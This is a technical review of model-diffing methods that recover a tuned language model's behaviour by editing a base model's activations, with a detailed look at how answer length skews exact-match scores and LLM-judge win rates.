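The stored data exclude the prompt tokens because the study concerns what tuning changes while a model is answering. Excluding them may leave out an important part of the difference, since Minder and colleagues found that much of a chat model's behaviour depends on information at the template markers just before the response.

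Uyar then trains one module for each layer. It has the encoder, TopK rule and decoder of a sparse autoencoder, but its input is the base model's state, standardised to put the entries on a common scale. The decoder turns the strengths $z$ that TopK keeps into a predicted difference, $\hat{\Delta} = Dz + b_{\text{dec}}$. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) explains that TopK avoids the effect of the L1 penalty, which shrinks every strength towards zero. Shrunken strengths would make the difference added in an edit too weak.

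Unlike the difference autoencoder in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Uyar's module needs the tuned model only during training. But it reads the base model's state at a single token and has no access to the rest of the prompt. Suppose the tuned model solves a sum because one of its layers retrieves a number from the prompt that the base model fails to retrieve. If the base model's state contains no trace of that number, the module has no basis for predicting it. A decision such as whether to stop may be easier to predict, since the base model's state may already show that an answer has just ended.

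### Adding the prediction while the model writes

During the base model's forward pass, the surrogate changes its state at each chosen layer:

$$h'^{(l,t)} = h^{(l,t)}_{\text{base}} + \alpha_l\,\hat{\Delta}^{(l,t)}$$

The gate $\alpha_l$ is a single number that sets the strength of the edit at layer $l$. Uyar calibrates one gate per layer and uses it for all prompts and tokens. The final version edits one middle layer and one late layer.

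For example, suppose the base state is (0.2, −1.0, 3.1) and the true difference is (0, 1.5, 0). The encoder produces the strengths (0.5, 2, 0) for three features, and $k$ is 1, so TopK keeps only the 2. If that feature's direction is (0, 0.4, 0) and the decoder's constant is (0, 0.1, 0), the predicted difference is 2 × (0, 0.4, 0) + (0, 0.1, 0), or (0, 0.9, 0). A gate of 0.5 halves this to (0, 0.45, 0), so the edited state is (0.2, −0.55, 3.1), which is 30% of the way from the base state to the tuned model's (0.2, 0.5, 3.1).

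The base model's remaining layers process the edited state and produce the next token. The surrogate is now used in conditions that differ from its training. The edited model continues from its own output instead of the tuned model's, so one unusual token can lead to text unlike any in the training data. The edit at the middle layer also changes the state that reaches the late layer, but the late module was trained on unedited states.

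It is also unclear whether the edit affects the first token of the answer. A transformer predicts each token from its state at the previous one, so it predicts the first answer token from its state at the last prompt token. If the edit applies only at answer tokens, the unedited base model predicts that first token. The paper's subtraction example fits either possibility. The base model starts with "45 - 4 = 41" and the edited model writes "41", but Gemma 3 splits numbers into digits, so both outputs begin with the token 4.

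### Results on the held-out prompts

Uyar did not use the test prompts for training or for choosing a version of the edit. The KL column gives each version's average divergence from the tuned model over the tokens of the tuned model's answers, measured under teacher forcing. The other columns describe answers each version generated itself.

| Version | KL divergence | Capability | Gap recovered | Mean length in tokens |
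|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 1.256 | 0 | 0 | 47.38 |
| Tuned model | 0 | 0.377 | 1 | 11.92 |
| Base model with full surrogate | 0.901 | 0.070 | 0.186 | 16.65 |
| Base model with average difference | 1.251 | 0 | 0 | 46.99 |
| Base model with late-layer surrogate only | 0.906 | 0.067 | about 0.18 | no exact figure |

The full surrogate lowers the KL divergence by 28.3%:

$$\frac{1.256 - 0.901}{1.256} = \frac{0.355}{1.256} \approx 0.283$$

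The gap recovered follows from the capability scores:

$$\frac{0.070 - 0}{0.377 - 0} \approx 0.186$$

These scores correspond to 21 passes out of 300 for the edited model and 113 out of 300 for the tuned model. The bootstrap interval for the gain excludes zero, so the gain is unlikely to come only from a lucky selection of prompts.

The edit shortens the average output by 30.73 tokens, compared with a full difference of 35.46 tokens between the base and tuned models. The surrogate therefore closes about 87% of the gap in length but less than 19% of the gap in capability.

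Some of the 21 passes come from this brevity. In the subtraction example, the base model already gets the right answer, so the edit did not teach it to subtract. The edited model passes only because it stops after "41".

### Comparing the surrogate with an average vector

The decoder adds its constant, $b_{\text{dec}}$, at every answer token, whichever features are active. The surrogate might therefore work mainly by pushing every state in one fixed direction. To test this, Uyar added the average activation difference, instead of a learned prediction, to the base model.

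The average vector had almost no effect. It lowered the KL divergence by 0.005, or 0.4%, shortened the average output by 0.39 tokens and produced no passes. This is good evidence that the surrogate depends on adjusting its edit to the base model's current state. However, Uyar does not say whether the average vector received its own calibrated gate, which weakens the test because a useful direction can fail when applied at the wrong strength.

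The comparison doesn't show that the edit has to be sparse. An ordinary dense network, in which every unit can be active at once, could also adjust to the current state. Uyar reports no such network for Gemma 3 4B, but Uyar's *Same-Size Capability Transfer Reveals a Performance–Localization Tradeoff in Deterministic Function Calling* makes the comparison with a dense network on smaller, one-billion-parameter Gemma models. The task was function calling, in which a model picks a software tool and writes a valid command for it, or declines if no tool fits.

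The starting model succeeded on 3.8% of the test cases, and a copy trained for the task succeeded on 17.8%. A sparse TopK module raised the starting model's success rate to an average of 16.6% over three training runs, and a dense module with almost the same number of parameters raised it to 21.8%. A single steering vector, tested at a range of strengths in one run, reached 10.8%, closing half of the gap between the starting model and the trained copy.

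These results are a reason not to credit the 4B surrogate's success to sparsity. They are weaker evidence about the transfer of skill, because the gains came almost entirely from declining requests that no tool could serve, which the trained copy never did correctly. The trained copy did well on cases that used renamed tools and required an exact command, with a success rate of 53.4%. On those cases, the starting model's success rate stayed at 0.16% with the sparse module, the dense module or the steering vector.

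### Using only the late layer

Uyar also tested a surrogate that edits only the late layer. It lowers the KL divergence by 27.9%, to 0.906, and scores 0.067 for capability (20 passes, one fewer than the full surrogate). The middle layer therefore adds very little beyond the late layer, and Uyar advises against treating the use of two layers as essential.

One explanation is that tuning changes late layers most. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B. On web text, the two versions have similar activations at matching depths throughout the network, but on prompts that test instruction following, their activations are much less similar in the later layers. The paper suggests that early layers handle tasks such as parsing and basic grammar, which both versions need, while instruction tuning mainly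 targets functions in later layers.

The edit's position in a late layer could also explain the result. An edit close to the output can directly raise the probability of a particular token, such as an end marker, but the model has few layers left in which to use the edit for further calculation. If so, a late edit would be better at changing how an answer ends than at solving a problem. Uyar doesn't report editing only the middle layer, so the experiment can't show whether an earlier edit would recover a different set of answers.

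### Poor reconstruction at the late layer

Although the late layer does most of the work, its module predicts the activation differences badly. Uyar measures the quality of the predictions with $R^2$, which compares their error with the error from always predicting the average difference. In its usual form, with $\bar{\Delta}$ as the average difference over the tokens, it is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \|\Delta^{(t)} - \hat{\Delta}^{(t)}\|^2}{\sum_t \|\Delta^{(t)} - \bar{\Delta}\|^2}$$

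$R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for predictions worse than that. Uyar reports a negative $R^2$ for the late layer under teacher forcing but does not give its value.

Predictions can have a negative $R^2$ and still be useful. Suppose the true differences at three tokens are 1, 2 and 3, and the module predicts 2, 4 and 6. The squared errors add up to 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. Always predicting the average, 2, would give 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so $R^2$ is 1 − 14/2, or −6. Yet multiplying the predictions by a gate of 0.5 would make them all correct. Uyar doesn't say whether the reported value was calculated before or after applying the gate, so part of the poor score could be an error of scale.

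$R^2$ also gives the most weight to the numerically largest parts of the difference, even if the next token hardly depends on them. The average-vector test suggests that this matters here. The average difference has an $R^2$ of about 0 by definition, which is better than the late module's, but adding it barely changed the model's output, while the late module had a much larger effect.

A poor $R^2$ is tolerable if the goal is only to change the output, but the late module's negative value is a more serious problem for interpreting its features, because they don't add up to an accurate account of what tuning changed at that layer. A feature could help the base model stop without matching anything the tuned model does internally. Uyar accepts this limit and doesn't claim that the surrogate reconstructs both layers well.

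### What the capability score measures

The tuned model passes none of the 100 factual questions, so the capability score reflects only mathematics and formatting. Leaving out the factual questions would raise the tuned model's score to 56.5% (113 of 200 prompts) and the edited model's to 10.5% (21 of 200), but the gap recovered would still be 0.186 (10.5 / 56.5).

Uyar doesn't explain the zero. Exact match may have rejected correct answers that came in a full sentence, particularly because the neutral frame is unfamiliar to the tuned model. The questions could also have been too hard. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives the base model 65.8% on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, but the tuned model only 4.0% on SimpleQA, which also tests factual questions. We can't choose between these explanations without the questions or the rejected answers.

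The base model scores zero on Uyar's maths prompts, but in Google's tests it solves 38.4% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on the previous generation, suggests that base models are sensitive to formatting and that tuned models understand formatted questions better. The base model could therefore fail every maths prompt in Uyar's test because of the frame and the strict scoring, even though it can do some mathematics.

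For these reasons, Uyar calls the measured capability "short-format execution" rather than general competence in answering questions. Uyar doesn't divide the edited model's 21 passes between maths and formatting, or report in how many of the maths passes the base model had already written the right number before it continued.

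## How much other sparse interventions recover

Two studies of reasoning models report recovering much more of the gap than the 0.186 that Uyar found. Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of working before they answer. This training differs from ordinary instruction tuning and usually changes output length in the opposite direction. Uyar's tuned model wrote about a dozen tokens per answer, while a reasoning model may write thousands on a hard problem.

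Developers train these models in two main ways. In distillation, the model learns to imitate solutions from a stronger reasoning model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own solutions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

### A sparse adapter beside every MLP

In each transformer layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the MLP, a small network, processes each position separately. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) try to describe how tuning changed the MLPs. Their base model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their tuned model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 samples from its larger R1 model.

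They start from the tuned model and put the base model's MLP back into each of the 28 layers. Beside each one they add a transcoder adapter, a sparse network that has to supply whatever the base MLP lacks. With $h_{l-1}$ as the residual stream entering layer $l$, the layer computes

$$h'_l = h_{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{\text{tuned}}_l(h_{l-1}), \qquad h_l = h'_l + \text{MLP}^{\text{base}}_l(h'_l) + T_l(h'_l)$$

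The adapter $T_l$ has an encoder, a ReLU step and a decoder, like a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to output the difference between the tuned MLP's output and the base MLP's. If the base MLP produces (1, 0) at some token and the tuned MLP produces (1, 2), the adapter should produce (0, 2). Each adapter has 8,192 features, for a total of about 229,000 across the network. Attention and all other weights outside the MLPs come from the tuned model.

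Only the adapters change during training, which minimises five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{state}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{bridge}}^{\text{adapter}\to\text{tuned}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{bridge}}^{\text{tuned}\to\text{adapter}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}}$$

The output loss is the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of the tuned model and those of the version with adapters. The hidden-state loss is the squared distance between the two models' residual streams, relative to the size of the tuned model's residual stream. The sparsity loss is an L1 penalty on feature strengths, weighted by the lengths of the decoder directions.

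The two bridging losses measure how interchangeable the models' layers are. During training, one model runs up to a randomly chosen layer, the other model's remaining layers continue from its state, and the loss measures how far the final prediction is from the tuned model's. Hu and colleagues also trained an adapter without these losses. Its hidden states still closely matched the tuned model's, but mixing its layers with the tuned model's made its predictions worse. A small numerical error can evidently affect later layers a good deal, just as Uyar's late module could change the output despite a large numerical error.

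All 28 adapters train together, so each one learns from states that the earlier adapters have already changed. This avoids a weakness of Uyar's surrogate, whose late module trained on unedited states. But the adapters still train on fixed text, 50,000 reasoning transcripts (about 380 million tokens) from a third model, QwQ-32B.

### How closely the adapters match the tuned model

Hu and colleagues first measured top-1 error, the share of positions at which a model's most probable next token differs from the tuned model's. They measured it on five million tokens generated by the tuned model.

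| Version | Top-1 error |
|---|---:|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid: tuned model with the base MLPs and no adapters | 28.5% |
| Sparsest adapters (0.1 active features per layer and token) | 13.6% |
| Densest adapters (about 10 active features per layer and token) | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with its MLPs fine-tuned directly | 8.5% |

The hybrid shows how much the tuned model's attention and other non-MLP weights contribute to the agreement. They reduce the error by 10.7 points, to 28.5%, before any adapter is added, so only the further reduction can be attributed to the adapters.

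The last row is an estimate of the best result available from changing the MLPs. Some error is hard to avoid because the tuned model learned from different and more plentiful data. The densest adapters recover 19.3 of the 20 points between the hybrid and this estimated limit, and the sparsest recover 14.9. The sparsest adapters average about three active features per token across the whole network (0.1 × 28), so a sparse description can capture most of the MLP changes' effect on the next token.

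### Accuracy and length return together

The models then wrote their own answers to three sets of mathematics problems (MATH500, AMC23 and AIME25) and to the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. The adapters typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gain from reasoning training. On AIME25, for example, the hybrid got 5% right and a version with 1.4 active features per layer got 26%. Fine-tuning the MLPs directly left a similar gap, which suggests that the remaining shortfall is due more to the training data than to sparsity.

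The versions with adapters also recovered the tuned model's response length, writing around 4,000 tokens per answer on MATH500 and 13,000 on AIME25. The hybrid averaged 1,237 tokens across the four tests.

This result alone can't separate ability from verbosity. The longer responses may contain the working that leads to the right answer, or the adapters may have separately restored better mathematics and a habit of writing more. Accuracy and length would rise together in either case. Hu and colleagues later tested the link more directly by removing features that produce hesitation words such as "wait".

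A classification of the features gives some reason to suspect two changes. A language model sorted 7,000 of them by the text that activates them and the tokens they promote. It classified about 48% as general language, 37% as technical content in mathematics, science or code, and 8.6% as behaviour typical of reasoning models. Hu and colleagues suggest that much of the effect of reasoning training may come from increased domain knowledge. But these percentages count a rare, weak feature the same as one that changes every answer, and a feature that is active on equations doesn't necessarily contain new knowledge about them.

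The hybrid may score poorly just because its attention weights had adapted to different MLPs. About 32% of its responses broke down into repetition, compared with 0.2% for the tuned model and 3% to 12% for the versions with adapters. The test shows that the tuned attention is not enough by itself, but measuring how much it contributes once the adapters are in place would require running the same adapters with the base model's attention.

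Hu and colleagues cut each response where repetition began and measured the length of what remained. Loops therefore add little to their average lengths but account for most of the base model's length in Uyar's test.

### A few vectors and a live selector

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) use far fewer directions in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. Their method, constructive model diffing, builds the difference between two models from interpretable parts, adds those parts to the base model and measures how much performance this recovers. They suspect that a base model can already perform individual reasoning steps and that tuning mainly teaches it when to use each one.

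To find the kinds of step, they collected the tuned model's solutions to 12,102 questions and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages. The dictionaries they selected have 5 to 15 features, compared with 73,728 in Minder and colleagues' crosscoder. A language model named each feature based on example sentences, giving names such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Answer Declarations".

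Next they trained one steering vector per category. The base model read the tuned model's solutions, and the researchers marked the tokens that it would not have chosen itself. At each of these positions, the autoencoder identified the category from the tuned model's state. Training then adjusted that category's vector $v_c$ to make the base model more likely to produce the tuned model's token. The edit, at a layer about 37% of the way through the network, is

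$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \alpha(h_{\text{base}}, c)\,v_c$$

where a small network sets the strength $\alpha$ from the base model's state and the category $c$.

As the base model writes a new answer, the tuned model reads the same text alongside it. If both would choose the same next token, that token goes into the answer. If they disagree, the autoencoder picks a category from the tuned model's current state, and the corresponding vector steers the base model. For example, if the base model is about to state an answer while the tuned model would begin a calculation, the autoencoder might choose a calculation vector, and the base model then picks its token again. The base model's new choice is used even if it still differs from the tuned model's.

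### Recovery after RL and after distillation

Venhoff and colleagues tested nine model pairs ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four of the tuned models come from Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), a project that trains base models with RL. Four others are distilled from R1, and the ninth, QwQ-32B, had distillation-style training followed by RL. The tests were MATH500, GSM8K (school-level word problems), and 1,000 further competition problems from the Hendrycks-MATH collection.

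The steered base models recovered about 76% of the gap on average for the RL-trained pairs. The paper reports 11% for pairs that learned from demonstrations, which matches its detailed results only if QwQ-32B is included. The four purely distilled pairs average about 8.5%. An earlier version of the study (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reported up to 91% recovery across a smaller set of models, so that figure shouldn't be mixed with the current ones.

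Three pairs share the base model Qwen2.5-32B. Of these, the two without QwQ-32B give the clearest comparison, because the base model was tuned only with RL in one and only through distillation in the other.

| Tuned model | Test | Base score | Steered base score | Tuned score | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ORZ-32B (RL) | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 93.6% | 11.5% |
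| | MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% | 12.2% |
| | Hendrycks-MATH | 65.7% | 80.6% | 95.9% | 49.2% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B (distilled) | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 31.8% | 23.3% |
| | MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% | 23.4% |
| | Hendrycks-MATH | 65.7% | 69.7% | 97.5% | 12.5% | 23.7% |

The distilled pair needed steering at about twice as many tokens and recovered much less. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation also changes the steps themselves. In line with this account, the steering vectors for RL-trained pairs became much better at predicting the tuned model's tokens during training.

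Another explanation, which Venhoff and colleagues accept as possible, is that the method is worse at finding what distillation changed. A distilled model imitates another model's style, so many of the disagreements may concern wording that one vector per category cannot reproduce. Recovery also grew with model size among the distilled pairs. The two smallest pairs recovered almost nothing, and their steered versions sometimes scored below the base model. The researchers think this is because larger base models can already carry out more of the steps in the demonstrations.

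The results table doesn't give response lengths, so it can't show whether steering also made the responses longer. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the responses, and its verdicts agreed closely with human grading. This grading probably depends less on a clean ending than Uyar's exact match does, so the gains are better evidence of correct mathematics.

### Which parts of the method matter

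Venhoff and colleagues ran controls on two RL-trained pairs, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and averaged the results over GSM8K and MATH500. The full method recovers about 77% of the gap for each pair.

| Change to the method | Gap recovered |
|---|---:|
| Random category, with the learned vectors kept | 20% to 28% |
| Random vectors of the same length, with the right category kept | −28% (1.5B), −13% (32B) |
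| Random vectors and random categories | −8% (1.5B), −1% (32B) |
| Steering at random positions | −8% (1.5B), 28% (32B) |

Random vectors make the model worse, so the gains depend on the learned directions. The other controls show that the gains also depend on which learned vector is applied and when. With a random category, though, the method still recovers roughly a quarter to a third of what the full version does, so some of the benefit must come from applying any learned vector at a moment of disagreement.

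Both the timing of the steering and the choice of category depend on the tuned model, which has already processed the whole problem and computed its own next step. In principle, these choices could carry enough information to supply an answer, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors at a few positions can't. A choice among 15 categories conveys up to log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits. A 400-token solution with 12% of its tokens steered has 48 such choices, or up to 187 bits, and a three-digit answer takes about 10. Broad categories such as "Problem Decomposition" are very unlikely to encode digits, but the selector does give the base model a signal each time its output is about to diverge from the tuned model's.

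*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports large gains from intervening at a few tokens, using a more direct method. A small base model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, generates most of the answer. Where its prediction differs sharply from that of Qwen3-8B, a much larger reasoning model, the larger model generates one token and the small model then continues. With about 8% of tokens replaced, the small model outperformed the reasoning-tuned model of its own size.

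The largest disagreements tended to come early, most often about 5% of the way through a response. Words about planning made up 1.9% of all tokens but 14.1% of the 1% of tokens with the greatest disagreement. An early choice of approach affects everything the base model writes afterwards, so a low share of edited tokens doesn't mean the model received little help.

None of the four controls replaces the live tuned model with a selector that reads only the base model's states. Testing such a selector would show whether the base model can be taught when to use each step without the tuned model running alongside it.

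### What each method borrows from the tuned model

All these methods either learn from a tuned model or its outputs beforehand, or use an existing tuned model. They differ in how much of the tuned model they still use while the edited model generates its answer.

| Method | Borrowed while answering | Added to the base computation | Reported recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyar's surrogate | Nothing beyond the surrogate's trained parameters | Sparse modules at two layers | 18.6% of a short-format score |
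| Hu and colleagues' adapters | Attention and other non-MLP weights | Sparse adapters at 28 layers | Typically 50% to 90% of the accuracy gain |
| Venhoff and colleagues' steering | A complete tuned model that selects positions and categories | 5 to 15 vectors and a network that sets their strength | About 76% after RL, 11% for the other pairs |

Borrowed attention can bring a token information that the base model would have left elsewhere in the prompt. Uyar's surrogate doesn't get this help. Hu and colleagues also checked where their features get their input, and found that the features' activations matched better when recomputed from the tuned model's states than from the base model's. A module that reads only base states would probably have trouble reproducing some of these features.

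A live selector helps differently because it responds to mistakes as they happen. After the steered model makes an unusual choice, the tuned model receives that choice as input with the rest of the text and can steer the next step in response. Uyar's surrogate has no second model to detect an error.

The borrowed model doesn't have to be large. *Logit Grafting*, a study presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, takes the scores that a small tuned model gives to each possible next token, subtracts those of its own base model, and adds the difference to a larger base model's scores:

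$$z_{\text{edited}} = z_{\text{large base}} + \alpha\left(z_{\text{small tuned}} - z_{\text{small base}}\right)$$

If tuning raised the small model's probability for a token from 10% to 40%, then with $\alpha$ = 1 the method multiplies the larger model's probability for that token by four, then rescales all probabilities to sum to one. Applying the difference from a 1.5-billion-parameter pair to a 7-billion-parameter base model recovered 84% to 92% of the gap on mathematics tests and changed only 4% to 13% of the tokens. Because the method uses no interpretable features, recovering much of the gap while changing few tokens is not evidence that an experimenter has found the internal features responsible.

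### Why the percentages do not share a scale

The figures of 18.6%, 50% to 90% and 76% are not directly comparable, and do not show that steering is four times as effective as Uyar's surrogate, because the methods borrow different amounts and have different gaps to close. Uyar's base model starts at zero on a strict test that rejects a right answer followed by rambling, while Qwen2.5-32B starts at about 61% on MATH500 with a more flexible grader. An edit that only taught a model to stop after answering could therefore do well on the first test but add little on the second.

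Prompts also affect the size of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues gave the base model a bare question both with and without steering, so the prompt can't explain the improvement from steering. But they also told the tuned models to reason step by step, which may account for part of the gap between the base and tuned models. Hu and colleagues gave their base model worked examples and ran the tuned model without them. They allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer, while Venhoff and colleagues allowed only 2,048, so long reasoning had less chance to improve scores in the Venhoff study.

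The percentage of error removed can depend on the starting point, even within one experiment. Hu and colleagues' sparsest adapters remove 65% of the top-1 error when measured from the base model (from 39.2% to 13.6%), but 52% when measured from the hybrid, which already has the tuned attention.

The percentage of the gap recovered also doesn't show how many more questions a model answers correctly after an edit. On MATH500, steering raised the base model in the smallest RL-trained pair from 27.3% to 36.2%, a gain of 8.9 points that recovered 95.3% of a very small gap. The 32-billion-parameter ORZ pair gained 20.7 points on the same test but recovered only 59.8% of its gap.

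## How answer length distorts capability scores

When asked to compute 45 - 4 and give only the final number, Uyar's base model writes "45 - 4 = 41" and then repeats the prompt, while the edited model writes "41" and stops. Exact-match scoring marks only the second output correct, although both contain the right answer.

### Two factors in one score

To pass exact match, an output needs the right content in the right form:

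$$P(\text{pass}) = P(\text{correct content}) \times P(\text{required form} \mid \text{correct content})$$

In this example, the model must write nothing before the answer and stop right after it. The base model's output breaks both rules. It would still have failed if the model had stopped after "45 - 4 = 41", because "45 - 4 =" comes before the answer.

These invented numbers show how the two factors combine:

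| Version | Correct content | Required form, if correct | Exact match |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Edit A | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Edit B | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Tuned model | 60% | 90% | 54% |

Edits A and B both score 15 points higher than the base model, and so recover 15/49, or 31%, of the gap. However, edit A gets no more answers right than the base model, and edit B gets fewer.

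Exact-match scores also barely rise when a model that rarely stops gains new ability. If the base model's rate of correct content rose from 50% to 60% and its form rate stayed at 10%, its score would rise from 5% to 6%. With the tuned model's form rate of 90%, the same improvement would add 9 points. The amount of the 49-point gap that comes from content therefore depends on the order of the improvements. It is 1 point if content improves first and 9 points if form does.

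When the form factor is zero, exact match is zero regardless of the model's capability. Uyar's base model is probably close to this extreme, since it passes none of the 300 capability prompts. If an edit enabled the model to do arithmetic but didn't reduce its rambling, the model would probably still score about zero.

The published averages don't show how much of the surrogate's 0.070 gain comes from form. The subtraction prompt is one clear case of a gain from form, but it is the only maths output in the paper.

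In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated the two factors in a similar experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with reinforcement learning and graded its answers in three ways. Strict accuracy counts right answers inside a fixed wrapper, lenient accuracy counts right answers with or without the wrapper, and the wrapper rate counts all answers that use the wrapper, right or wrong. They then took the features that training had strengthened and added their directions to the starting model's residual stream at layer 27.

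| Version | Strict accuracy | Wrapper rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| Starting model with added features | 0.192 | 0.600 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.533 |

The added features recovered 114% of the gap in strict accuracy, but lenient accuracy changed only modestly. The features made the model wrap far more answers, while the share of wrapped answers that were right (strict accuracy divided by the wrapper rate) fell from 54% to 32%.

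The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a base model. Training also changed more than form. When Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408. The formatting changes came first, with about 86% of the feature strengthening complete within 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly.

### Reconstructing verbosity carryover

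Uyar measures length behaviour with verbosity carryover but prints no formula for it. The published values fit the average of two shares. One uses the mean output length, $L$, and the other uses the brevity excess, $B$, which measures how far outputs overshoot a length limit in the prompt:

$$\text{carryover} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{edited}}}{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{tuned}}} + \frac{B_{\text{base}} - B_{\text{edited}}}{B_{\text{base}} - B_{\text{tuned}}}\right)$$

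The brevity excess is 46.00 for the base model, 0.52 for the tuned model and 1.42 for the full surrogate. The surrogate's carryover is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{30.73}{35.46} + \frac{44.58}{45.48}\right) = \frac{1}{2}(0.867 + 0.980) \approx 0.923$$

which is the published figure. The formula also gives the published 0.886 for the surrogate with its verbosity mask subtracted, and it matches the other rows to within rounding, with one exception. One baseline edit, which keeps only a few highly active features, makes outputs 0.08 tokens longer than the base model's. The formula gives −0.001 for it, and the paper prints 0.001. The true calculation may drop the sign or differ in some small way, so the formula remains a reconstruction.

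Because the tuned model is the brief one in this study, an edit that lowers carryover has usually made the answers longer.

The base model also appears to have stopped generating at a limit of 48 tokens, though Uyar doesn't state the limit. Its average output, at 47.38 tokens, is just below 48. The brevity excess of exactly 46.00 would result if every output in the brevity group ran to 48 tokens against a limit of two words, as in the one brevity prompt printed in the paper. Four edits with almost no effect also have an excess of exactly 46.00, which would be an odd coincidence without a token limit.

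If the limit was 48 tokens, very few of the 600 base outputs ended on their own. About 10 outputs of roughly 12 tokens each, the length of the tuned model's answers, would be enough to lower the average to 47.38. That would explain why the base model scores zero on exact match.

It would also make carryover depend on the limit. With a limit of 96 tokens, the base average would be about 95. If all the edited model's outputs ended on their own, its share of the length shift would rise from 0.87 to 0.94 without any change to the edit.

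### Judges that favour longer answers

Extra text lowers exact-match scores, but it may raise scores from a judge of open-ended answers. The standard example is AlpacaEval, whose judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's on 805 instructions. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested how far the score moves when only the requested length changes. A version of GPT-4 won 50% of comparisons against itself by definition. With the same weights, it won 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

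Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, with answers $z_m$ and $z_b$, the probability that the judge prefers the model is

$$q = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms represent the general quality of each model, and the last term represents how hard the instruction is for each model. The middle term is the effect of length. It divides the difference in length by its standard deviation and flattens large values, because the hundredth extra sentence matters less to a judge than the first. Setting the middle term to zero and averaging the predictions gives the corrected win rate.

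If a model's quality and difficulty terms cancel out, its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and its length coefficient $\phi$ is 1, then the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76. The judge then prefers the model 68% of the time. Without the length term, the win rate is 50%.

After the correction, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 had win rates of 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

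The length correction has weaknesses. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) shows that changing the requested length can still move one model's corrected win rate from 23% to 29%. Dubois and colleagues also gamed the correction by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the bad results to the short answers' length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced this to 12.2%.

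The regression can separate quality from length only if the difference in length varies from one instruction to the next. When comparing a base model with its tuned version, it may not. If one model always runs to the limit and the other always stops early, the difference is nearly constant, and there is little basis for attributing the judge's preference to either quality or length.

Measurements from 2026 disagree about how much length still biases judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one padded to about 2.8 times the length of the other. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie, so the bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) instead measured the correlation between length difference and verdict on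 ordinary pairs of answers from MT-Bench. Its 21 judges included all five of Soumik's.

| Judge | Soumik: bias towards the padded answer | Norman and colleagues: correlation with length |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The correlation stayed below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues read this as a sharp fall from the bias that studies reported in 2023, but they measured it with only one set of instructions to the judge. The padded pairs test length bias more directly because padding changes little besides length. Ordinary answers also differ in accuracy, tone and layout, which can hide an effect of length. However, there are only 50 padded pairs. GPT-4o's score amounts to a net two pairs and Claude's to a net six, so only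 the three positive scores are clearly different from zero.

The same judges did well when the extra length was useful. On 25 pairs in which Soumik had cut one answer off partway, the judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. Anyone planning to use a judge can run both tests on it first.

Automatic scorers can also be biased towards short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models, which score answers during preference tuning, on solutions to school-level maths problems. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the correct solution above an incorrect one 81.2% of the time when the correct one was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. For a DeBERTa reward model, the figures were 49.5% and 83.7%, a strong bias towards verbose answers.

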